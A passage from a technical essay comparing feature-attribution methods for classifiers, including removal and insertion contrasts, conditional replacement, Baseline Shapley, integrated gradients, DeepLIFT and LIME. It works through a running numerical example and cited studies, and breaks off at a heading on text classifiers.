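Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on medical images, medical exam questions and patient tables. MCal often kept the frequencies of the predicted classes closer to those on complete inputs than retraining or changing the network's architecture did. Filling table cells with the mean gave inconsistent results. XGBoost, a tree-based model, sometimes did worse when they used its built-in handling of missing values.

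This measure of success would count some sensible behaviour as bias. When nearly all the evidence is gone, the best guess is often the most common class for every input, but the predicted classes then no longer have their usual frequencies.

There is also a difficulty with using MCal for single swaps. If the same correction applies to both the input and the swapped input, b cancels:

R(z(x)) − R(z(x with aᵢ)) = W[z(x) − z(x with aᵢ)]

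A constant push towards "healthy" on every incomplete scan would therefore remain in the contrast, rescaled by W. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each share of missing features, which they found worked better than a single correction. Separate corrections could remove such a push if the complete input has its own.

### Drawing the replacement from the data

Another remedy is to replace a feature with values that are plausible given the rest of the input. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, used this idea in prediction difference analysis, which they applied to photographs and brain scans. Adapted to logits, the removal contrast becomes

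conditional removal contrast = z_c(x) − average of z_c(x with a new value for feature i)

where the new values follow the distribution of feature i given the input's other features. For a tall person, the replacement weights would mostly be those of tall people. Sarpong and Commey point out the cost, which is that someone has to model this conditional distribution.

Plausible replacements reduce the influence of strange inputs, but they also reduce the score of any feature that the others predict well, as in the simulation by Fumagalli and colleagues. In the original running example, suppose that x₁ is 1 in 90 percent of the cases with x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1, and 0 in the rest. The average logit after replacing x₁ is 0.9 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5, so the conditional removal contrast is only 0.5, compared with 5 for the fixed anchor. If x₁ always equals x₂, the conditional contrast is zero, even though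 x₁ has the largest coefficient of the three features when each acts alone.

Removing one part at a time can still cause problems when the replacements are realistic. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) reports that prediction difference analysis can fail on saturated classifiers, whose output hardly responds to further changes in the evidence.

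### Credit for features the model never uses

Conditional replacement can also give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) showed this in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* with records of 442 diabetes patients. They trained a linear model to predict disease progression over a year from ten features. The fitted model used only three: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The other seven had coefficients of zero, yet Shapley values with conditional replacement gave all seven non-zero scores. Baseline Shapley, which uses a fixed reference value instead, gave them zero.

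A smaller example from the same paper shows how this happens. The model's output is x₂², so x₁ plays no part in it. Nearly all the data consist of two equally common cases, (1, 1) and (1, 2), and a third case, (5, 5), is very rare. The average output is therefore about 2.5, while the output for (5, 5) is 25. These are the scores for (5, 5):

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchor (1, 1), removal or insertion | 0 | 24 |
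| Conditional replacement, removal | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional replacement, insertion | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Conditional replacement, Shapley values | 11.25 | 11.25 |

The values x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 5 always occur together, so x₂ can be inferred from x₁ alone. Insertion therefore credits x₁ with the whole rise in the output. Removal gives x₁ no credit, as with any feature the model doesn't use, because changing such a feature alone never changes the output. But removal also gives x₂ no credit, because its missing value can be inferred from x₁. Neither conditional contrast distinguishes the feature the model uses from the one it ignores.

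If the law forbids a lender to use an applicant's sex and the lender's model doesn't use it, an auditor who relies on a conditional score could still conclude that it does.

The diabetes result comes partly from correlation and partly from how Sundararajan and Najmi estimated the conditional averages. They averaged over training patients who matched the person being explained. If every value in a person's record is unique, matching on any one of them leaves only that person, so all the features get the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make every value unique and so give body mass index and sex equal scores. Matching on similar values instead of identical ones reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

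### Does behaviour on impossible inputs matter?

Supporters of plain replacement, which ignores the other features when choosing the new value, want to know what the model computes. They see the relation between weight and height as a fact about people, not the model.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) reply in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that a model's outputs on impossible inputs may be irrelevant to what it does in practice. A model could be correct on all realistic data and still get misleading scores because of its outputs on unrealistic data. They also cite work in which researchers built models that relied solely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for realistic records but behaved differently on unrealistic ones. Shapley values with plain replacement then gave the sensitive feature no credit. In the running example, setting k = 5 in the extra term similarly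 reduces the removal contrast of x₁ to zero without changing any realistic prediction.

But Taufiq and colleagues don't recommend ordinary conditional replacement, because it can give two correlated features similar scores when the model uses only one. Their method, ManifoldShap, uses plain replacement but discards the swapped inputs that fall outside a chosen region, such as the region where real data occur. For a single removal, the average logit after replacement would be

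average of z_c(x′)g(x′) / average of g(x′)

where x′ is a swapped input and g(x′) is 1 if it lies in the region and 0 otherwise. In practice, a separate classifier estimates g.

Taufiq and colleagues found this less sensitive to changes in the data's distribution than conditional replacement. But it doesn't fully remove the problem of unused features. If g accepts only the three cases in Sundararajan and Najmi's small example, x₁ = 5 can only be paired with x₂ = 5, so the unused feature again gets 22.5 under insertion and a Shapley value of 11.25.

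Software also differs. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used Shapley tools default to plain replacement. The package described in *shapr* (2025) computes conditional values instead, on the grounds that plain replacement gives misleading conclusions when features are highly dependent. Analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods for high-stakes decisions, rated one plain version the clearest. That version draws every missing feature independently, which makes impossible combinations even more common, so clarity to analysts is a poor guide to whether the swapped inputs are realistic.

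Plain replacement is better for checking whether a model uses a particular input, which conditional replacement can't reliably show. It can still create impossible inputs, so the replacement values should produce combinations that could occur where possible. When two features are so closely related that no realistic swap separates them, a score for the pair is more trustworthy than two separate scores. Conditional replacement is suited to measuring how much knowing a feature's value helps us predict the model's output, including through what we can infer from it about other features.

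### Filling in a picture and editing attributes

For images, a generative model can fill the replaced region with realistic content. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) generated a region's contents from the rest of the image and searched for the regions whose replacement most changed the classifier's decision. They reported more compact and relevant saliency maps than earlier methods, with fewer artefacts.

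Newer image generators can remove a whole object from a picture. *What Do They See?* (2026) applies this to driving models. For each road scene, it creates one altered picture per detected object, replacing only that object with realistic background. The aim is for any change in the model's output to reflect the missing object and not an unnatural patch of colour or blur. An engineer usually wants to know how the output would differ if, say, a pedestrian were absent. A conditional draw may not show this, because it could fill the gap with another pedestrian.

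The generator introduces its own errors, however. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which studies how people and vision-language models describe scenes, identifies two. The generator fills the gap with what it predicts belongs there, and it may alter parts of the picture outside the gap. To check for the first error, the researchers recreated all 1,306 altered scenes with a different type of generator. Their main finding, a difference between people and models, remained statistically significant. The check is useful, but two generators can share the same bias, and an average result can hold even if the scores for individual pictures change.

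It is also possible to edit an attribute, such as whether a person wears glasses, instead of choosing which pixels to replace. Because pixel changes too small to see can alter a prediction, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, work with a compressed code for the image:

1. An encoder converts the image into a short list of numbers.
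2. The method adjusts these numbers step by step until the classifier's output reaches a chosen target.
3. A generator turns the adjusted numbers back into an image.

On handwritten digits, this changed a 4 into a 9 by extending and curling its left prong. For photographs of faces, Goldwasser and Hooker also trained models to recognise attributes such as smiling and wearing glasses. An attribute's score is the difference between its predicted values in the new and original images, divided by the attribute's range.

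That score measures how much the attribute changed, and not how much the change affected the classifier. An attribute that changed incidentally could score highly even if the classifier ignores it. Measuring its effect requires editing that attribute alone and recording the change in the logit. The starting point should be the image after encoding and decoding, because even an unedited copy may differ slightly from the original. Writing G for the generator, e for the image's code and e′ for the edited code, the attribute's removal contrast is

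z_c(G(e)) − z_c(G(e′))

This method makes the swap in the compressed code, and its score isolates one feature's effect only if the edit changes that feature alone. If making a face look older also adds glasses, the score measures the combined effect of both changes.

### Effects passed on through other features

Holding the other features fixed can also be unrealistic because one feature may cause another. When a borrower's balance rises, so does the share of the credit limit in use. A swap that changes only the balance misses any effect on the logit that passes through that share.

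In the running example, suppose x₁ is a cause of x₂, with x₂ equal to 0.8x₁ plus a remainder. At the input, x₂ is 1, so the remainder is 0.2. Replacing x₁ with 0 while holding x₂ at 1 lowers the logit by 5, which is the direct effect. If x₂ instead responds to the change, it falls to 0.2 and the logit falls from 5.5 to −0.3. The total effect is 5.8, and the extra 0.8 is the indirect effect through x₂.

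Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, build this distinction into integrated gradients. The user supplies a causal graph, which specifies the features that cause other features. The method then trains a model sⱼ to predict each caused feature j from its causes. As the input moves along a straight line from the anchor at α = 0 to x at α = 1, the score of feature i is

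∫ (∂z_c/∂xᵢ)(dhᵢ/dα) dα + Σⱼ ∫ (∂z_c/∂xⱼ)(∂sⱼ/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dα) dα

Here hᵢ is the part of feature i that its own causes don't predict, and the sum covers the features that i directly causes. The integral before the plus sign is the direct effect, and the sum is the indirect effect. With the same relation between x₁ and x₂, the running example gives:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary integrated gradients | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
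| Direct effect | 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| Indirect effect | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Causal integrated gradients | 5.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

The method moves 80 percent of the credit for x₂ to its cause, x₁, and the scores still add up to the gap. x₁ would receive that 80 percent even if the model used only x₂. Like conditional replacement, causal integrated gradients can therefore credit an unused feature, but only if that feature causes one the model uses, not if the two are merely correlated. Michiels and colleagues describe their method as true to the data rather than to the model, and say it isn't meant for finding a model's quirks.

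In simulations with known causes, the method ranked the features at the start of the causal chains almost perfectly by their true causal effects. Ordinary integrated gradients and conditional Shapley values did much worse. The test favoured the method because it used the simulation's true equations for how features affect one another instead of learning them.

Michiels and colleagues trained a network on real immune-cell data to recognise cells exposed to interferon-β, a signalling protein. Their method was better than ordinary integrated gradients at ranking the genes that regulate the response, but worse at ranking the genes whose activity differed most between exposed and unexposed cells. Many of the latter probably change as a result of the response rather than drive it.

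The causal graph doesn't have to be perfect. In tests with deliberately damaged graphs, adding false causal links did little harm, but deleting or reversing true ones made the results worse. A common cause missing from the graph is harder to deal with, because the method attributes the missing cause's influence to the direct effects of the features that share it.

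## Relation to Shapley values and integrated gradients

Removal and insertion each measure a feature against a single background, which is the rest of the input for removal and the rest of the anchor for insertion. In the running example, with (0, 0, 0) as the anchor again, x₁ scores 5 against one background and 2 against the other, and neither set of scores adds up to the gap of 6.5. Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients both produce scores that do add up to the gap, and both come from the economics of dividing a joint cost among the people who caused it. Baseline Shapley averages the effect of the swap over many backgrounds, while integrated gradients moves all the features together in very small steps.

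### Averaging over every order

Suppose we start at the anchor and switch the features to the input's values one at a time, crediting each feature with the resulting change in the logit. In the order x₁, x₂, x₃, the logit goes from −1 to 1, then to 5 and 5.5, so the features get 2, 4 and 0.5. If we switch x₂ first, x₂ gets 1 and x₁ gets 5. The changes in any one order add up to the gap between the anchor's logit and the input's, but whichever of x₁ and x₂ we switch later gets the whole interaction.

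Baseline Shapley, as Sundararajan and Najmi define it, averages each feature's change over all n! orders. x₁ comes before x₂ in half of the orders, so its score is (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5. Likewise, x₂ scores 2.5. The change for x₃ is 0.5 in every order, so its score is also 0.5. The CounterShapley scores in the section on anchors come from the same calculation, with a counterfactual as the anchor.

Many orders put the same set S of features ahead of feature i, so the average can also run over sets:

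Baseline Shapley score of i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [z_c(a with x_S and xᵢ) − z_c(a with x_S)]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and the factorials count the ways to arrange the features before and after i. When S is empty, the difference in brackets is the insertion contrast, and its weight is (n − 1)!/n! = 1/n. When S contains all the other features, the difference is the removal contrast, also with a weight of 1/n. Insertion and removal are therefore the feature's contributions when it comes first and last in the ordering. Their combined weight is two thirds with three features and one tenth with 20.

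The formula is simpler in terms of the anchored decomposition. An interaction g_T enters the logit when the last member of T switches, and each member is last in the same share of the orders, 1/|T|. Therefore

Baseline Shapley score of i = Σ g_T / |T|, over all T containing i

Shapley values split each interaction equally among the features involved. Insertion leaves interactions out, and removal gives each feature the full amount of every interaction it is part of. If no interaction involves more than two features, the Shapley score is exactly the midpoint of the two contrasts, for example 3.5 when they are 2 and 5. A user who knew that a model had no larger interactions could compute exact Shapley scores in 2n + 2 runs. With larger interactions, the midpoint is wrong. For the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ from the second section, the midpoint for x₃ is 1.5, but its Shapley score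 is 1⅓.

### Why removal scores are not Shapley values in general

Researchers who work on language models call the removal contrast a leave-one-out score. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, compare it with the Shapley value by separating the last position from the others:

Shapley score of i = (1/n) × removal contrast of i + contributions from all earlier positions

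The decomposition proves that leave-one-out scores and Shapley values differ in general. They agree only if a feature's average contribution in the earlier positions equals its contribution in the last one. In the running example, x₃ meets this condition, but x₁ doesn't, because it contributes 5 in the last position and 2.75 on average in the other two. Their conclusion that leave-one-out scores can't be Shapley values if the earlier positions contribute anything is too strong. In an additive logit, a feature contributes the same amount in every position, so the earlier positions supply the missing (1 − 1/n) of the removal contrast and the two scores are equal.

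The difference between removal contrasts and Shapley values matters most for redundant features, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out. Suppose the output is the maximum of two features, both equal to 1, and each has a reference value of 0. Swapping either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so both removal contrasts are zero, but each feature's Shapley value is ½.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from the gradient, the list of slopes that give the rate at which the output changes with each feature. A slope at the input alone can mislead, so they average it over the straight line from the anchor to the input and multiply by the distance the feature travels:

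integrated gradients score of i = (xᵢ − aᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂z_c/∂xᵢ (a + α(x − a)) dα

The integrated gradients formula applies to any single output, here the logit. The slopes in the running example are 2 + 6x₁x₂ for x₁, 1 + 3x₁² for x₂ and 0.5 for x₃. On the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), every feature equals α, so the slopes become 2 + 6α², 1 + 3α² and 0.5. Their averages are 4, 2 and 0.5, which add up to 6.5.

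The integrated gradients attributions sum to the total change in output for any continuous function that is differentiable at almost every point on the line from the reference to the input. Over a tiny step along that line, the output changes by the sum of each feature's slope times that feature's movement. Adding up these changes over all the steps gives the total change, by the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to a path.

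Software replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5 percent of the integral, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the scores add up to the gap and using more points if they don't. With 20 points, the running example gives 4.15, 2.08 and 0.5, for a total about 3.5 percent too high. With one point, which in their formula is the input x, the method becomes a well-known shortcut, the gradient at x times the difference xᵢ − aᵢ. The shortcut gives 8, 4 and 0.5, for a total almost twice the gap.

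### The exact link to a single swap

A swap is also an integral of slopes. Moving feature i alone from aᵢ to xᵢ, with the other features at the input's values, gives

removal contrast of i = (xᵢ − aᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂z_c/∂xᵢ (x with feature i at aᵢ + α(xᵢ − aᵢ)) dα

The insertion contrast has the same formula with the other features at the anchor's values. Removal, insertion and integrated gradients therefore average the same slope and differ only in where the other features are during the move. For x₁, whose slope is 2 + 6x₁x₂, the calculation is:

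- With x₂ held at 1, the slope rises from 2 to 8 and averages 5, the removal contrast.
- With x₂ held at 0, the slope stays at 2, the insertion contrast.
- With x₂ rising alongside x₁, the slope is 2 + 6α² and averages 4, the integrated gradients score.

Multiplying the gradient by the difference is a shortcut that uses only the slope of 8 at the end of the move. For x₂, it gives exactly the removal contrast of 4 because the slope, 1 + 3x₁², doesn't depend on x₂. The shortcut is also exact for any other feature in which the logit is linear when the remaining features are held at their input values. One gradient calculation can then replace n removal runs.

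If the input x and the anchor a differ in only one feature, the straight line between them runs along that feature's axis, so integrated gradients, removal and insertion all equal the gap between the two outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom Sensitivity(a) requires that feature to get a non-zero score whenever the outputs differ. They show that the gradient violates this axiom for the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays flat. With an input of 2 and an anchor of 0, the slope at the input is zero, so the gradient gives the feature a score of zero. The swap and integrated gradients both give it 1, the latter because the slope is 1 over half of a line of length 2.

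The axiom guarantees nothing about removal when several features differ, as the zero contrasts for the maximum show.

### All the methods on the running example

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal contrast | 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Insertion contrast | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Baseline Shapley | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Gradient at x times difference | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 12.5 |

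The rows differ only because of the term 3x₁²x₂, which adds 3 to the logit when both features are at 1. Removal credits the full 3 to each feature, and insertion credits it to neither. Baseline Shapley gives each feature 1.5. Integrated gradients gives 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The gradient shortcut gives 6 to x₁ and 3 to x₂, for a total of 9, three times what the term adds to the logit.

The 2 to 1 split matches the ratio of the exponents. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) considers a product of powers of the features' distances from the anchor. Let mᵢ be the exponent of feature i and M the sum of the exponents. At fraction α along the straight line, the slope for feature i, multiplied by the feature's full distance, is mᵢα^(M−1) times the product's final value. The integral of α^(M−1) from 0 to 1 is 1/M, so feature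 i gets the share mᵢ/M. In the running example, this is 2/3 for x₁ and 1/3 for x₂. The shortcut triples the term because it omits the division by M, which is 3 here.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer the integrated gradients rule to an equal split. In their example, the function is (x₁ − a₁)¹⁰⁰(x₂ − a₂), and x₁ and x₂ are each 2 above their anchor values, a₁ and a₂. Baseline Shapley divides the output of 2¹⁰¹ equally between the two features, which they consider naive. Integrated gradients attributes 100/101 of the output to x₁.

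This argument is reasonable for features that vary continuously, but much weaker for yes-or-no features. If x₁ can only be 0 or 1, then x₁² equals x₁, so 3x₁²x₂ and 3x₁x₂ are equal for every possible input. Replacing the first term with the second doesn't change the swap or Shapley scores. The integrated gradients scores change from 4 and 2 to 3.5 and 2.5, because they depend on the model's slopes at values such as x₁ = 0.5, which no record contains.

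### When the methods agree

For a linear logit, all five methods give feature i its coefficient times xᵢ − aᵢ. For an additive but curved logit, the methods still agree, except for the gradient shortcut. For example, if a feature contributes x² to the logit and moves from a reference value of 0 to 1, the shortcut gives it 2 and the other four methods give it 1.

Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients agree on a wider class of models. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two are equal for products in which each feature appears only to the first power, such as x₁x₂ or x₁x₂x₃, so they are also equal for any sum of such products and functions of a single feature. Many regression models with interaction terms have this form.

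A squared feature inside a product breaks the equality. From the formulas that Feng and colleagues give for the term βx₁x₂², the difference between the two scores of x₁ simplifies to

β(x₁ − a₁)(x₂ − a₂)² / 6

In the running example, where x₁ is the squared feature, the disagreement is 3/6 = 0.5, the difference between the two attributions to x₂, 2.5 and 2. Because the formula multiplies three distances, halving the distance to the anchor in both features reduces the disagreement to an eighth. The choice of method may therefore matter little when the anchor is nearby.

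### Disputes over how to divide an interaction

Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley give different attributions for the minimum of two features. With an anchor of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the minimum at the input is 1. Integrated gradients gives the entire 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller feature all along the straight line from anchor to input. Baseline Shapley gives each feature ½, because the output rises only when both have switched to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues, who present this example, call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

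If x₁ then increases from 1 to 4, the minimum rises to 3, but under integrated gradients all of it is attributed to x₂, which is now the smaller feature. The score of x₁ falls from 1 to 0, even though raising x₁ never lowers the output. The Shapley score of x₁ rises from 0.5 to 1.5. Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity, the axiom that rules out such a fall, and integrated gradients does not. Integrated gradients may also be undefined when features are exactly tied. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that the slopes of the maximum are undefined at every point between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

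Other examples favour integrated gradients. Sundararajan and Najmi use the function (x₁ + x₂)³, with a reference input of (0, 0) and an actual input of (5, 1). The output rises by 216. Integrated gradients assigns 180 of this to x₁ and 36 to x₂, while Baseline Shapley assigns 170 and 46. Because the slopes for the two features are equal everywhere, one might expect equal credit per unit of change. Integrated gradients gives both features 36 per unit, whereas Baseline Shapley gives x₁ 34 and x₂ 46.

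A set of shared axioms explains how both methods can be principled and still disagree. For smooth functions, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn cite an earlier theorem about methods that have four properties:

- completeness;
- linearity, so that the scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their scores;
- dummy, so that a feature the model doesn't use scores zero;
- non-decreasing positivity, so that no feature scores below zero if the output never falls as features move from the anchor towards the input.

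Any method with the four properties averages integrals of the logit's slope over paths from the reference to the input on which no feature reverses direction. The properties don't determine which paths to use. Baseline Shapley averages over n! paths that change one feature at a time, while integrated gradients uses a single straight path.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, uses symmetry to justify the straight path, claiming that no other path always treats interchangeable features alike. Later work, including a 2021 paper by Lerma and Lucas, found counterexamples. The symmetry rule applies only when two interchangeable features have the same input value and the same reference value. A method can therefore satisfy the rule by following the straight path in those cases and a curved one in all others.

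Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the argument by adding affine scale invariance, which says that converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius must not change its score. This forces the path to keep the same shape for every input and anchor. Together with symmetry, it singles out integrated gradients among methods that use one path without reversals. Their three other characterisations each rest on a different distinctive requirement, in the first two cases alongside more widely shared axioms:

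- Proportionality requires scores in proportion to the features' values when the output depends only on their sum and the anchor is zero.
- Symmetric monotonicity requires that a feature with slopes at least as steep as another's everywhere scores at least as much per unit of change.
- The exponent rule fixes the scores of products of powers, and a continuity condition extends them to smooth functions through polynomial approximations.

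These proofs show what a user commits to by choosing integrated gradients, but not that everyone should want those commitments. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more natural for investors sharing a return than for features of a model, and they doubt that one method is best for every purpose. For yes-or-no fields, I expect few users to want scores that depend on values between yes and no, so Baseline Shapley is the more natural choice. Proportionality is attractive for interchangeable quantities, such as the amounts in several bank accounts.

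Shapley values and integrated gradients also evaluate the classifier on different inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that off-distribution mixtures of the input and the reference in Shapley calculations could cause artefacts. With a black reference image, integrated gradients evaluates the classifier on dimmed copies of the photograph, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider more realistic.

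Even when the points on the path resemble the training data, however, the slopes there depend on the logit's values just off the path. Suppose again that x₁ and x₂ are equal in all the training data, and add kx₁(x₁ − x₂) to the running example's logit. The new term is zero on all the training data and at every point of the straight path. But it changes the slopes along the path by kα for x₁ and −kα for x₂, so the integrated gradients scores become 4 + k/2 and 2 − k/2. The Shapley scores shift by the same amounts. Since the training data can't determine k, both methods have the problem described in the previous section.

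### DeepLIFT and LIME

DeepLIFT compares every unit inside the network with its reference value and passes the resulting ratios of changes back to the features. Like a swap, it takes large enough steps to get past flat regions. But ratios of finite changes don't obey the chain rule as slopes do, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues call the missing property implementation invariance and give the example of max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)) and max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂)), which are equal for every input. With an input of (3, 1) and a reference of zeros, DeepLIFT gives the features 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second. Computing Shapley values layer by layer also lacks this property. Sundararajan and Najmi show that it gives x₃ half the credit for x₁x₂x₃ if the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first,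 and a quarter if it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first. Single swaps, Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients all have implementation invariance. Adding the same function to every class's logit can still change their scores for a single logit, because the altered logit is a different function.

LIME's linear model doesn't depend on how the network is built either, but it depends on which altered inputs the user samples and the weight each one gets. Fitting it to only the input and its single removals gives the removal contrasts. Fitting it to all eight combinations of the running example, weighted equally, gives coefficients of 3.5, 2.5 and 0.5, which match the Shapley scores because the only interaction is between two features. Giving more weight to combinations near the input moves the coefficients towards the removal contrasts. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LIME may sample only a flat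 part of the function and so miss a feature that matters. For example, for 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, samples between 1.5 and 2.5 all give an output of 1, so the fitted coefficient is zero.

### How far apart they are in practice

Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo compared Baseline Shapley with integrated gradients on simulated tables. For each of two known formulas, they generated 10,000 cases, trained a neural network on them and explained 100 points relative to the centre of the data. The first formula was additive in five features, so the two methods should agree on it exactly. A network only approximates the formula, however, and can introduce small interactions. The methods differed on the fitted network, but not substantially. The second formula had eight features and included a product with a square, a maximum and an absolute value. The methods disagree on that formula itself, and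 fitting a network increased the disagreement only a little.

Given such small differences, Feng and colleagues recommend Baseline Shapley for tabular data because it also works for tree-based models. A tree's output is flat between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and integrated gradients would score every feature at zero however large the gap. The recommendation is sensible, but the evidence that the differences are small comes from two simulated formulas with few features.

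Images give a very different result. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, compared integrated gradients with Shapley values on a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. They explained class probabilities, not logits. They measured the squared difference between each estimated heatmap and a near-converged Shapley heatmap, relative to the size of the Shapley heatmap. Integrated gradients stayed above 1.1 on this measure, which is worse than the 1 that a heatmap of zeros would score.

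Their method joins the two through a step size. It works as follows:

1. Put the n features in a random order and cut the order into steps of m features.
2. Begin at the anchor and move the features in the first step to the input's values together, along a straight line, scoring them with integrated gradients.
3. Leave those features at the input's values and do the same for the next step, until every feature has moved.
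4. Average the scores over all orders.

A step size of 1 gives Baseline Shapley, and a step size of n gives integrated gradients. In the running example, a step size of 2 leaves one feature to move alone at the end. The scores of x₁ and x₂ are 4 and 2 if x₃ moves last, 2 and 4 if x₂ moves last, and 5 and 1 if x₁ moves last. Their averages are 3.67 and 2.33, which lie between the Shapley scores of 3.5 and 2.5 and the integrated gradients scores of 4 and 2.

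Schut and colleagues prove that, at every step size, their method satisfies eight axioms, including completeness, symmetry and affine scale invariance. Their practical version samples a limited number of feature orders and one random point per step. Its estimates are correct on average, but any particular set may not add up to the logit gap between the input and the reference.

Its main advantage is speed. For ResNet-50 on a full-size photograph, one order took 696 seconds when the features moved one at a time and 0.23 seconds when they moved in eight steps. On the clothing network, eight steps with enough sampled orders came very close to the Shapley scores. A converged Shapley heatmap would have taken too long to compute for the larger networks, so the evidence for them is less direct.

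They also replaced the highest-scoring pixels first and measured the average probability that remained, where lower was better. On ResNet-50, their method scored 0.014, integrated gradients 0.060 and a random ranking 0.160. This test used the same all-zero replacement as the scores, which gave the same kind of advantage as in the tests of blurred anchors. When the scores used a black anchor and the test replaced pixels with white, integrated gradients did better, at 0.080 against 0.183 for their method. Their method still did better with several other mismatched pairs.

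### What each method costs

| Method | Computation for n features | With 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference | 1 gradient | 1 gradient |
| Integrated gradients | m gradients | 20 to 300 gradients |
| Removal contrasts | n + 1 runs | 21 runs |
| Baseline Shapley, sampled | n + 1 runs per order | 21 runs per order |
| Baseline Shapley, exact | 2ⁿ runs | 1,048,576 runs |

Calculating a gradient takes longer than running the classifier once, but it gives the slopes for all the features together. This makes little difference for a table with 20 columns, where swapping every feature takes 21 runs and may be faster than integrated gradients. It saves much more time for a photograph, because the number of gradients needn't grow with the number of pixels.

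Computing gradients also requires a differentiable model and access to its internals. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the output scores has to use swaps or Shapley estimates based on swaps.

### What completeness buys and what it hides

Completeness gives the scores a common scale, so a score of 2 can be read as a share of a gap of 6.5. This matters when the output is itself a quantity, such as an insurance premium. Users can also add up scores for groups of features. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Pairs of atoms joined by a bond accounted for 46 percent of the prediction score, and all other pairs for −3 percent.

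Completeness is a weak test of quality. Switching the features in one arbitrary order satisfies it, and so would giving the entire gap to x₃. Schut and colleagues also cite a proof that methods with both completeness and linearity can do no better than guessing on some tasks.

Complete scores can also be mistaken for the effect of changing a feature. The Shapley score of x₁ in the running example is 3.5, but swapping x₁ between its two values changes the logit by 5 if x₂ is 1 and by 2 if x₂ is 0, never by 3.5. An additive model with the logit −1 + 3.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ has the same Shapley scores, and there the swap changes the logit by 3.5 whatever the other features are. Someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell which of the two models they came from.

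Shapley values also do not distinguish between the maximum of two features, where either one is enough, and the minimum, where both are needed. At (1, 1), both functions give Shapley scores of ½ and ½, although their removal contrasts differ. For a table of moderate size, it is therefore worth reporting removal and insertion next to a complete score. Readers can then see from a large difference between the two contrasts that the complete score averages unequal effects.

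## The same swap in text classifiers and inside language models

In a text classifier, the features are words or tokens, which are the whole words and word pieces that a tokenizer splits the text into. The anchor is a second text. To test whether a toxicity classifier reacts to the name of a religion, one can take the sentence "My neighbour is Muslim", change the last word to "Christian" and compare the logits for "toxic". If the logits are 0.4 for the original sentence and −0.3 for the changed one, the change of name accounts for the difference of 0.7. Removal and insertion give the same result here because the sentences differ in only one feature.

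### Why words are awkward to swap

Deleting a word shifts every word after it. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" moves "good" from fifth place to fourth. Language models use position in their calculations, so the change in the logit includes the effect of this shift.

Replacing the word keeps the other words in position but can break the grammar. Changing "apple" to "pear" in "an apple" leaves "an pear", which is rare in the model's training data. A long surname or a large number can also span several tokens. Replacing only one of them leaves part of the original behind, and replacing the whole name with one that has fewer tokens shifts the positions again.

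Researchers often avoid these problems by choosing convenient words. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a language model responsible for a task, uses only names that form a single token in every model tested. It also leaves two model families out of the arithmetic task because their tokenizers give each digit its own token. Its results therefore come from text that splits into tokens more neatly than most text does.

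### Checking a suspected cue with rewritten texts

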